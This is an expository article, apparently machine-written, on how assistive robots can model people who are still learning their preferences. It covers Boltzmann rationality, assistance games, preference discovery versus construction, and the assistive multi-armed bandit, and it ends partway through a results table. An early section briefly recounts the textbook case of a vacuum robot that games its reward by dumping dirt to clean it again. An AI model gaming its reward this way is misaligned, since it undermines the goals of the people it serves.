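# Assisting people who are still learning what they want: how a robot can model and influence human preference learning

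## People who are still finding out what they want

Preference learning is the study of how a machine can work out what people want from what they do and say. News feeds, film recommendations and household robots all depend on it. Most of its methods assume that people already know what they like. A smaller body of work deals with *learners*, people who have tried only some of the options and find out how much they value each one by experiencing it. A robot (a term that here includes software assistants) helping a learner has to rely on choices and orders based on limited experience.

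*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with the example of someone trying out different layouts for their desk while a personal robot watches and tries to help. If the robot's software assumes that the owner already knows what they want, it will count every trial layout as a preference. It will conclude that the layout that stood longest is the favourite, and the robot might start restoring it each evening, when the owner was only testing it. A robot that allowed for the experimenting would be slower to draw that conclusion. More usefully, it could also show the owner a layout they had never considered, perhaps one that is better for their posture.

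The example assumes that a best layout for this owner already exists. Preferences may also form or change while people are working out what they want, which is a separate difficulty.

### How robots usually learn preferences

A robot needs some measure of success, usually a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. It is easy to make mistakes when writing a reward function by hand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

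Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour instead of relying on a hand-written rule. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They also encountered its main technical difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits any behaviour. This ambiguity need not prevent an algorithm from copying a skill. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presented an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward function, yet performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the expert's actions to compute a probability for each candidate reward function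 rather than choosing just one.

That depends heavily on there being an expert. The assumption suits driving, where a robot can watch skilled drivers, much better than it suits the desk, since nobody is an expert on a layout they have never used.

Even experts slip, so later methods relaxed "optimal" to *noisily optimal*: the person knows their preferences and usually picks the best option, with random errors. Chan and colleagues point out that the usual assumption has a second half, which is that the preferences stay fixed. The standard formula for such a person is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality. If option $i$ has reward $r_i$, then

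$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta r_j)}$$

where the sum runs over all the available options. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come ever closer to choosing the best option every time. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) lists three independent origins for the formula: Duncan Luce's choice axiom of 1959, Daniel McFadden's random-utility model of 1974, and the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics.

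Suppose the owner gets a reward of 2 if the desk is by the window and 1 if it is against the wall. With $\beta = 1$ they pick the window 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 3$, 95% of the time. For a given $\beta$, the owner picks the worse spot less often when the difference in reward is larger.

The robot learns from choices by inverting the formula with Bayes' rule, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Say it starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that the rewards are 2 for the window and 1 for the wall, or the reverse. With $\beta = 1$, each day that the desk stands by the window multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by about 2.7. After three days the odds are 20 to 1, and the robot is 95% sure of the first hypothesis. Now suppose that the owner put the desk there on Monday as a trial and has never sat by the wall. The robot is still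 95% sure, even though those three days contain very little information about how the two places compare.

The same interpretation applies to more than choices of furniture. Jeon and colleagues treat physical corrections, spoken instructions and pressing the off switch as choices that roughly maximise reward. A person who switches the robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. When the person is still learning what they want, an instruction reflects what they expect to like based on what they have tried so far, which complicates the robot's decision about when to obey it.

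Setting $\beta$ low treats learners as if they were merely careless, and it only delays the robot's mistake. With $\beta = 0.1$, the desk robot needs thirty days by the window instead of three to become exactly as sure. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) recommends a similar change for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains chatbots on people's comparisons between answers. It suggests lowering $\beta$, which is normally fixed, where cognitive biases probably distort people's judgement. Random errors cancel out over many choices, but a learner's errors may not, because what they choose today depends on how yesterday's choice turned out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) states that Boltzmann rationality is not in itself a model of learning or exploration.

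Softmax remains the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, and it underlies both RLHF and a leading form of inverse reinforcement learning (Pitis, 2026). In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis derives the formula from axioms, the central one being that the relative preference between two actions should not depend on which other actions are available. But he offers the axioms as rules for how an artificial agent *should* choose, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way, let alone people who are new to their options.

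### Assistance games and the person who knows

In classical inverse reinforcement learning, the robot only observes people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified two problems with this. The first is that a robot that watches people get their morning coffee and adopts their reward function will try to get coffee for itself instead of for them, though this is easy to fix. The second is that an expert doing a task as usual is often a poor teacher. Someone who knows the robot is watching might explain the steps or show it where the spare coffee is.

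Their solution was to put the person and the robot in one cooperative game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which is now more commonly called an *assistance game*. The game starts with a randomly chosen reward parameter $\theta$, which encodes what the person wants. Only the person sees $\theta$. In every round, both observe the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on $\theta$. The robot therefore does well only if the person does well, and it learns about $\theta$ from what the person does.

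One example shows how much depends on how well the person knows their own preferences. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The person moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips. A robot that starts with no idea of $\theta$ and reads this as expert behaviour concludes only that $\theta$ is above one half, guesses 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04 on their own move, but the robot infers that they are close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person can teach the robot this way only if they know that their $\theta$ is 0.52 and not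 0.7, which someone who has hardly used staples would not know.

One reason to keep the assumption that the person knows the reward is that it reduces computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use the fact that the person is a "full information agent" to cut the complexity of solving the game by an exponential factor. Their method lets the person be less than perfectly rational, but the person still has to know the reward.

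Most current work also assumes that people already know what they want. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goal houses. In simulation, it cut the modelled human's building actions from about 200 to 158, and real players also needed fewer actions with its help. The reward parameters are "initially known only to the human". In practice, the human can see the finished house and the assistant cannot. The setup doesn't include people who decide what sort of house they like while building it.

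Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also state that the human knows the objective. In their block-building task, the robot can fail if it interprets the person's moves as those of an expert working alone. When it starts with less than a one-third belief in the shape the person wants, in some cases no move by the person will stop it from building the other shape. Their solution has the person choose moves that signal the goal, so the person must already have one.

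*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, models preferences that can differ from one round to the next, but the person still observes the current preference before acting in each round. The sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot change it.

There are exceptions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that the human knows the payoff "in the basic version" of the game, and he cites the 2019 bandit paper as the extension to people who don't know their own preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a system that recommends films to a user who is still sampling genres before settling on thrillers. They name the 2019 paper as the closest earlier work. Their system infers what the user likes, but the theory doesn't cover how its recommendations might help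 the user find out.

### Learning by trying: four breakfasts

The simplest mathematical model of a person learning what they like is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The person chooses repeatedly among several machines, or "arms", without knowing what each pays on average. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe the problem as a balance between staying with the option that has paid best so far and exploring options that might pay more later.

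A person who has just moved to a new town can choose from four breakfasts at the local café. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average enjoyment would be 8 for the eggs, 6 for the porridge, 5 for the yoghurt and 4 for the toast, but they don't know this yet. Any single breakfast can also be better or worse than its average. In the first four days they try each one once. The porridge, yoghurt and toast match their averages, but the eggs are overcooked and score 3.

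From then on they order whatever has the best record. This is the *greedy* strategy, and here it leads to porridge every morning. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes the danger, which is that a greedy chooser may sample the truly best option only once. The record for eggs stays at 3 because only eating eggs could change it. (The same paper defends greed in other settings: where the options are very numerous, being greedy within a random subset of them comes close to the best guarantee available. Four breakfasts offer no such cushion.)

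*Regret* measures the damage. It is the total reward lost, compared with choosing the best option every time:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the option chosen in round $t$. The four trial mornings add 2, 0, 3 and 4 points of regret, or 9 in all. Every later morning of porridge adds 2 more, so if the habit continues, regret after a year is 731. A strategy is *consistent* if its average regret per round goes to zero over time. Greedy choice is not consistent, because its average regret here approaches 2.

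The person lacks *exploration*, which means choosing an option to learn about it and not because it looks best now. Had they tried each breakfast for five mornings, they would have lost 45 points during the trials. The eggs would probably then have come out ahead, and regret for the year would have stayed at 45. But five mornings can still mislead, so a fixed trial period guarantees nothing in the long run. One reliable way to be consistent is to keep returning to every option forever, but less and less often, so that the records become accurate while the loss per morning shrinks. Even then, *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) reports that total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

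A robot that has been watching in the kitchen since the fifth day has seen the person eat porridge every morning. Under the softmax rule, it grows more confident each day that they prefer porridge, although they have learned nothing new about eggs since the first week. If it starts making porridge before they come down, it removes whatever chance remained that they would try eggs again. It could instead serve eggs now and then, and the person's later choices would reflect what they found. A person's choices and orders are evidence about what they have experienced so far, and the robot's actions affect what they experience next.

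Chan and colleagues built their model, the assistive bandit, on this loop. The person suggests an option, the robot decides which one to take, and only the person sees the reward. They simulated five kinds of learner on a four-armed problem lasting 50 rounds. Robots trained to help a person who already knows the rewards left four of the five worse off than having no robot. Robots trained on the right model of the learner improved results for four of the five, and the fifth already played close to optimally alone. Because the learners were simulated, the experiment shows that help based on the wrong assumption can do harm, but not how often it would harm real people.

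## Is the preference being discovered, formed or changed?

In the café example, the eggs were worth 8 to the person from the first morning, but the person didn't know it. Learning a fixed preference through experience is called *preference discovery*. In *preference construction*, the person has no preference until they encounter the options and some information about them, and these shape the preference they form. In *preference change*, one settled preference replaces another. A designer has to judge early which of these is happening, because that determines how to interpret the person's past choices.

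Someone new to a massage robot with three pressure settings chooses light for four sessions, medium for one and firm for the next five. They might have expected firm pressure to hurt and needed five sessions to work up to it. In that case, firm would have suited them best from the start, with a reward of 7, compared with 6 for medium and 5 for light. Or they might have had no view about pressure until the robot's screen mentioned that most regular users move up to firm. If the screen had recommended light, they would have settled on that just as happily. Or they might have known from years of ordinary massages that they liked light pressure, then wanted something stronger after they took up rowing in the second week.

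The record of choices is the same in all three cases. But the beginner's four light sessions produced 8 points of regret, while the rower's produced none, because light was the rower's best setting at the time. For the person who followed the screen, regret has no definite value because there was no best setting to compare with. A robot should treat the beginner's early choices as uninformed and the rower's as correct but out of date. With the third person, it should recognize that its own screen influenced the result.

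### The case for discovery

Economists have mostly assumed that people know what they like. Nelson allowed for some learning in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), which separated qualities that a buyer can check before paying, such as the style of a dress, from "experience qualities", which the buyer can't. Massage pressure is clearly an experience quality, so people have to try it, but Nelson's distinction doesn't settle whether they already have a preference before they do.

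The economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, the hypothesis is that everyone has coherent preferences, but that biases affect their choices when a task is unfamiliar. It predicts that with enough incentive and practice, people come to make choices that reflect those preferences.

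If people discover their preferences through practice, as Plott proposed, their odd choices should fade as they practice. The evidence is mixed. Sugden and three co-workers found that violations of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, often persisted after repeated practice with real incentives. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman also objected to Plott's method of explaining sensible choices by rationality and strange ones by psychology, which he compared to studying vision by explaining only the illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, so the error reveals how they judge distance in general. A robot that discards a learner's odd choices as noise may similarly lose evidence of how the learner makes choices in general.

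In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) assumed that people have to learn their tastes and studied the consequences. They had 646 online workers play a shopping game with bread and ten made-up fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value for each player, between 50 and 80 points a unit, and bread was always worth 65. Players started with a rough guess at each fruit's value, wrong by up to 25 points in some versions and 49 in others. Buying one unit revealed the true value. Each fruit had a 25% or 50% chance of being on sale in any round, players could afford three or six units, and the game lasted 10 or 20 rounds. Players earned real money for their points, $4.80 on average.

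Trying a new fruit meant giving up something familiar, so players left some fruits untried. By the end, 16% of those with 10 rounds and 50% of those with 20 had tried everything. Even in the longer game, 42% of players had missed at least one fruit that was better than bread, yet 86% bought nothing new in the last three rounds. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), by the same three economists, also concludes, from theory, that people never learn some of their preferences because sampling has a cost.

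The mistakes that lasted were mostly underestimates. A player who thinks a 55-point fruit is worth 75 will buy it and learn its real value, but one who thinks a 75-point fruit is worth 55 will keep buying bread and won't find out. The person who gave up on eggs after one bad breakfast made the same kind of mistake. By round 20, players undervalued the fruits they had never tried by 15 points on average.

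The losses were modest, with players earning about 95% of what they could have in the last round of the longer game. Delaney and colleagues expect larger losses when trying an option is a big commitment, as with a house or a job. Because the researchers assigned the values, their experiment shows how discovery can stall when a fixed preference exists, but not whether people have fixed preferences.

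### The case for construction

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Slovic doubts that people always have a preference before they are asked for one. He opens with an old story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks that people deciding about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar things are often in the third umpire's position, forming a preference while answering the question.

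The best-known evidence comes from gambling experiments, including one that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they were asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one asked more for the riskier one. If they were simply reporting a preference they already had, they should have ranked the bets the same way both times.

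The reversals probably occur because a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amounts to be won. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-monetary, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

In 1979, Plott and David Grether ran an experiment intended to discredit preference reversals. They designed it around thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A supporter of Plott could argue that these markets helped people discover their preferences, but people may instead have learned to be consistent because inconsistency was costing them money.

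The reversals show that the way a robot asks can determine the answer it gets. They don't prove that the person had no underlying preference, since someone could have a stable preference and be bad at turning it into a price. Slovic quotes earlier work in which he and two colleagues advised people who run surveys to think of themselves as architects rather than archaeologists, helping to build a value that the respondent can defend. In a later book, also called *The Construction of Preference* (2006), Lichtenstein and Slovic stress that people use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

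### Why consistency doesn't settle it

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, think both sides are right some of the time, because people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them, and those preferences settle with experience. They tested this with annoying noises because they needed something for which nobody had an existing taste. The 84 students in the study earned points by listening to sounds of different loudness and length, and were paid partly according to their points. After a warm-up, each student made 45 choices between pairs of sounds, heard the chosen sound each time, and then rated all ten sounds. Among students who had heard sounds in the warm-up without choosing between them, 35% of the first nine choices contradicted the final ratings, compared with 21% of the last nine.

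Students whose warm-up choices had been easy felt surer of their preferences than those who had faced hard trade-offs, but were no more consistent.

If constructed preferences become more stable with use, then a person who reliably picks firm massage today may have discovered that they like it or may have come to like it by choosing it repeatedly. Conversely, *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) shows mathematically that someone learning a completely fixed taste can produce the shifting, inconsistent evaluations usually associated with construction. This happens when they experience several things together. Suppose that every firm massage so far has come with heat. The person enjoys the combination but can't tell how much of the pleasure came from the pressure. After one firm massage without heat, their opinion of both pressure and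 heat may change sharply, even though their underlying tastes haven't changed.

*Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to a critic of the theory, points out that construction can influence how much people enjoy an outcome as well as what they expect to enjoy. The person who followed the screen's suggestion may actually enjoy firm massages more because of it.

### When there may be no preference at all

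People also answer questions when they have no preference. Most people asked whether to start with the left shoulder or the right would probably just pick one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that the human feedback used to train chatbots mixes such answers with genuine preferences and preferences made up on the spot.

Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence includes people who rated the same chatbot exchange more than once, on a scale up to 100. One person gave a reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54. The greeting gives a rater almost nothing to have a preference about, whereas the answer about West could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of 44 such contradictions to the absence of any preference, 14 to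 constructed preferences, 4 to mistakes in doing the task and 1 to a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These shares are weak evidence about feedback as a whole because they cover only ratings that had already contradicted each other. The sorting also depended on judgements about what each exchange contained.

In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. When two requests differed only in wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests, but it is still unknown whether doing so would produce a better chatbot.

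One reply is that inconsistency needn't be a problem, because someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a model can learn as such. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. But they object that the same statistics could come from someone who has no preference or who is reacting to the wording, and that a system that learns from either is learning the wrong thing.

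People's answers can also change while the underlying reward stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a delivery game in which they lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. They could reasonably judge a route by the points collected along it or by how good the driving decisions were. For example, a van that picks up coins while heading the wrong way does well on points but badly on decisions.

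The researchers tried to push people towards one standard or the other. Showing the relevant number next to each route worked for both standards, in groups of about 40. Training people to use one of the standards also worked, in groups of 10, but only the points training carried over to a different game. The lightest intervention replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a more pointed question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted answers slightly towards points, but asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect. Each group had only nine people, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

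Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to make feedback easier for algorithms to interpret, but their result also points to a risk for a robot helping a learner. Someone whose preferences haven't changed may still give different answers to "Which massage felt better?" and "Which did your back more good?" If the robot changes its question between March and April, it could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for a new preference.

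### Four practical tests

A robot can watch whether a person's choices shift after outcomes. If the cautious beginner tries a firm massage and enjoys it, they should start choosing it more often, and a painful session should put them off. The rower's switch came with a change in their life rather than a surprising massage. This test can therefore separate discovery from change if the robot knows what the person had already tried, but it can't separate discovery from construction, because constructed preferences also develop with experience. Stable choices also don't mean that the person has found what suits them best. Most players in the fruit game ended up with stable choices, but many of them had missed something better.

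The robot can also offer a trial of an option the person has rejected. Suppose they have always refused a firm setting, agree to one session and then keep choosing it. If they had never tried it before, they were probably acting on a pessimistic guess or had no real preference yet. A change in preference is the better explanation if they had tried it often and disliked it. The trial can't show whether it revealed a preference or created one. To help distinguish these, the robot could recommend the new setting to some users and simply offer it to others. If acceptance depends on the recommendation, the preference is partly constructed. The comparison has to be between people, or between features such as heat and speed, because each person gets only one first try of each.

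Rewording a question is an easier test than either. If someone asks for "gentle" pressure but turns down "light", they may be constructing an answer from the words, or they may have no preference. A learner who has a fixed taste but little experience of it could also fail, because they are guessing. Passing the test suggests that the preference is settled, but it could have become settled through discovery, construction or change. To detect change, the robot has to repeat the same question over time. A preference that has changed should shift once and then stay the same, whereas answers that don't reflect a preference will keep varying. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no consistency check will reveal when a person uses a word consistently but means something different by it. For example, someone who always asks for "firm" may mean slow.

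Finally, the person may ask for examples. A question like "What does medium feel like?" is a good sign that they lack experience, which makes discovery or construction more likely than a switch between two settled preferences. The question doesn't help distinguish discovery from construction. Hoeffler and Ariely describe an expectant father who looks at every stroller because he can't decide whether he wants a heavy one or a light one. He might be finding out what he always would have liked or making up his mind for the first time, and he would ask the same questions either way. A person who doesn't ask may still be inexperienced, like the students who felt sure of themselves after a few easy choices.

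## Setting up the robot's problem: the assistive multi-armed bandit

Chan and colleagues designed the assistive bandit for preference discovery, so each option's average reward is fixed from the start.

### One round at a time

Suppose a robot fetches someone's lunch from the office canteen. Each day has three steps:

1. The person suggests a lunch, based on what they have eaten so far and how much they enjoyed it.
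2. The robot decides what to fetch, which may be something else. It can use today's suggestion, all the earlier ones and its record of what it fetched.
3. The person eats the lunch and finds out how good it is. The robot doesn't.

In symbols, $h_t$ is the person's suggestion in round $t$, $a_t$ is the option the robot takes and $r_t$ is the reward. The person follows a *learning rule* $H$, which turns their experience into a suggestion, and the robot follows a strategy $A$:

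$$h_t = H(a_1, r_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

$$a_t = A(h_1, a_1, \ldots, h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, h_t)$$

Either of them may include some randomness. The rewards appear in the person's formula but not in the robot's.

The aim is to keep the team's regret low, and regret depends on what the robot fetches, not on what the person suggests. Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a suggestion affects only what the robot knows. A foolish suggestion therefore adds no regret if the robot ignores it.

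The team can always do as well as the person would alone if the robot fetches exactly what the person suggests, so the robot can do harm only by overriding suggestions. Its help is also limited, because it can't know more about the rewards than someone who saw all of them. Helping a learner is therefore at least as hard as playing an ordinary bandit.

Recent models of assistance give the robot more information than the lunch robot has. In the game studied by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant sees the reward after every round, while the lunch robot has to infer from later suggestions when it has done badly. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's model, the person can calculate what the robot currently believes, because its beliefs depend only on moves that both of them saw. The lunch robot can't calculate the person's beliefs, because they depend on how the lunches tasted.

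### Hidden rewards and hidden memories

The robot therefore faces a *partially observed Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model for making a series of decisions when some relevant facts are hidden. The hidden facts are how much the person would enjoy each lunch on average and what they remember about past lunches. The person's suggestions are evidence about both. An order for a sandwich could come from someone who has tried the curry ten times and dislikes it, or from someone who had one bad curry in their first week.

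The number of possible memories grows quickly. Suppose the person has had each of four lunches 12 times, and each time either enjoyed it or didn't. For each lunch, the number of enjoyable days could be anything from 0 to 12. That makes $13^4$, or 28,561, possible memories, and the robot needs a probability for each of them as well as its beliefs about the true averages.

*Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017), the undergraduate thesis that preceded the 2019 paper, proved that the robot's task reduces to a POMDP if the person's learning rule is fixed and the robot knows it. Finding the best strategies for the person and the robot together would be far harder, and also unrealistic, since people don't coordinate perfectly with robots. The reduced problem was still too hard for the standard planning method that Chan tried. In a 15-round game with four options, the method improved results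 for only one of five learning rules and worsened them for the other four.

Chan had more success with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a summary of earlier rounds in its internal state. The network is trained on simulated people until it chooses well, and this doesn't require listing the people's possible memories. The 2019 paper also uses this method.

### Taking turns and going first

The lunch robot hears a suggestion before every decision. Chan and colleagues also studied a *turn-taking* version, in which the person and the robot alternate, each choosing for both of them. This is harder in some ways, because the robot has to choose in the early rounds, when it knows very little. The person also keeps choosing in the late rounds, and may make random errors even after the robot has identified the best option.

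In the *preemptive* version, the robot goes first and either picks an option itself or lets the person pick. It sees the person's choice only when it lets them pick, and in those rounds it can't use what it has learned.

Chan's thesis gives a small preemptive example. Every morning, a person drinks tea or coffee. One is worth 1 to them and the other 0, but they don't yet know which. They lose 0.1 if they make the drink themselves, but the robot can make one before they wake up. If the person already knows their preference, the robot should wait a day, see what they make, and then make the same drink every morning.

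That plan works badly with a learner, because their choice on the first day is random. The robot makes the same drink from then on, whether or not the person likes it, so they get 0.5 a day on average. Without a robot, they would learn from one cup which drink they liked and get 0.9 a day from then on. The best plan is for the robot to make either drink on the first day, let the person choose on the second, and copy that choice afterwards. The person then gets the full 1 a day from the third day.

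### Helping someone who knows

Chan and colleagues began their theory with the easy case. In Proposition 1, the person knows what they like and suggests each option with a fixed probability, the best one most often. The robot takes whichever option they have suggested most often so far. It may choose badly at first, but its expected regret never exceeds a fixed total, however many rounds they play:

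$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le \sum_{i \ne *} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_*} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability that the person suggests option $i$, $\mu_i$ is its average reward, and the star marks the best option. In the proof, a worse option can lead the count after many rounds only if the person's random errors repeatedly favor it. The Chernoff bound, a standard result about repeated chance events, shows that the probability of this shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The expected loss per round therefore also shrinks exponentially, so the total expected loss is finite.

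Suppose someone suggests the better of two lunches 80% of the time, and the better one is worth 0.25 more. By the formula, the robot's total expected regret is at most 1.25. A robot that always followed the suggestions would lose 0.05 a day on average, so the counting robot comes out ahead after 25 days at the latest. No strategy for an ordinary bandit can guarantee a fixed limit like this, because regret there grows at least logarithmically over time.

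Proposition 3 gives a weaker guarantee under a looser condition. If the person suggests the best option most often, the robot that copies their most frequent suggestion is consistent, meaning that its average regret per round goes to zero. This is because the best option eventually becomes the most frequent suggestion and stays that way, after which the robot incurs no further regret.

### How a learner and a copying robot get stuck

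Learners don't always suggest the best option most often, because they may have given up on it. The copying robot can then fail forever. Chan and colleagues prove this in Proposition 4 for a greedy learner with two options, one whose average reward the person already knows and one they have never tried.

In the canteen, the familiar option is a sandwich, which the person enjoys 45% of the time. The new one is a curry, which they would enjoy 70% of the time. A good lunch counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, so the averages are 0.45 and 0.7. The person starts with a uniform prior on the curry, which means that they consider every average between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $s$ good curries out of $n$, their estimate is

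$$\frac{s + 1}{n + 2}$$

Before they have tried any curry, their estimate for it is 0.5, slightly better than the sandwich. They order the curry on day 1 and the robot fetches it. With probability 0.3, the curry is bad. In that case, their estimate falls to 1/3 and they order the sandwich on day 2.

The robot copies the most frequent suggestion and breaks ties in favour of the latest. On day 2 each dish has been ordered once, so it fetches the sandwich. On day 3 the sandwich leads by two to one. The person learns nothing more about the curry, so they keep ordering sandwiches and the lead grows. The team loses 0.25 a day for ever. This is *lock-in*, where the person and robot keep repeating an inferior choice because neither gathers evidence against it. Since the first curry is bad 30% of the time, the expected regret per day never settles below 0.075, so the team is not consistent.

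The robot didn't cause this, because the same person would also stall alone, as greedy choosers often do. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general proof that the greedy strategy fails in bandits. A sequel, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026), considers customers who each make several choices in a row and share their results with later customers. Each customer has some reason to explore for their own benefit, but there is always some chance that the group abandons the better of two options after a few tries. The sequel also suggests treating one person's separate bursts of activity as different customers. If that is right, a person's own occasional exploration won't reliably keep them from stalling, and exploration has to come from outside.

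Greedy learners are therefore a poor test of whether copying does harm. A better test is a person who chooses at random one day in ten, and so still orders the curry on 5% of days while they think the sandwich is better. Alone, unlike a greedy learner, they would eventually eat enough curries to learn how good it is, and after that they would lose only 0.0125 a day to random choices. The copying robot treats those occasional curry orders as slips and fetches the sandwich. If the first curry was bad, there is roughly an 85% chance that the robot never fetches another.

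### Trials that become rarer

The robot can fix the greedy case by fetching the curry on days 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, whatever the person orders. On other days it still copies the most frequent suggestion. This works only if the person judges a lunch the robot chose the same way as one they ordered.

If the day-4 curry is good, the person's estimate rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and they order curry on day 5. The sandwich is still ahead in the count, so the robot fetches another sandwich. On day 6 the count is tied and the latest order is for curry, so the robot switches to curry.

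The trial on day 4 goes this well 70% of the time. If it fails, the estimate drops to 1/4, and the person needs good curries on both day 8 and day 16 to return it to 1/2. The chance that they have come round to the curry at least once is about 85% by day 16 and 91% by day 64. A run of bad curries may put them off again later, but the trials never stop, so they always get another chance to correct the mistake.

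The trials lose little reward even if the robot is wrong about the curry. If the curry's true average were only 0.2, each trial would lose 0.25 on average, and the only ten trials in the first 2,048 days would lose 2.5 in total.

Proposition 2 extends this to any number of options. The robot tries each option in an endless series of trial rounds, spaced so that trials take up a shrinking share of the time. In every other round it takes the option the person has suggested most often. The person only has to be *noisily greedy*, meaning that they most often suggest the option with the best average so far. As in the café, the trials make the person's averages accurate, while the average loss per round from trials shrinks to zero. The best option eventually becomes the most frequent suggestion, so the team is consistent even though the robot never sees a reward and the person might not be consistent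 alone.

Hadfield-Menell notes that a single robot can help a family of learners, but that it may take arbitrarily long to settle on the best option. The counting rule makes this delay worse. Someone who came to prefer the curry only after day 1,024 would have to order it for about another thousand days before its count caught up with the sandwich's.

### Results over 50 rounds

A guarantee about the distant future does little for someone who will change jobs in three years. Chan and colleagues ran a simulation closer to that situation, with four options and 50 rounds. Each option gave either 1 point or 0, and its chance of giving 1 was drawn at random between 0 and 1. Someone who always chose the best of the four would score 40 points on average.

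The researchers trained one robot for each of five learning rules and a sixth for a person who knows the rewards but chooses at random 10% of the time. During training, the computer could use the simulated rewards to score the robots. In the test, the robots saw only the person's suggestions, as the model requires. The table shows how many points the person gained or lost compared with having no robot, averaged over 100,000 runs.

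| How the person learns | Robot trained on the right rule | Robot trained on a person who knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Epsilon-greedy:** picks the best average so far, but picks at random 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift:** repeats an option that just paid 1, otherwise switches at random | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| **Thompson sampling:** picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
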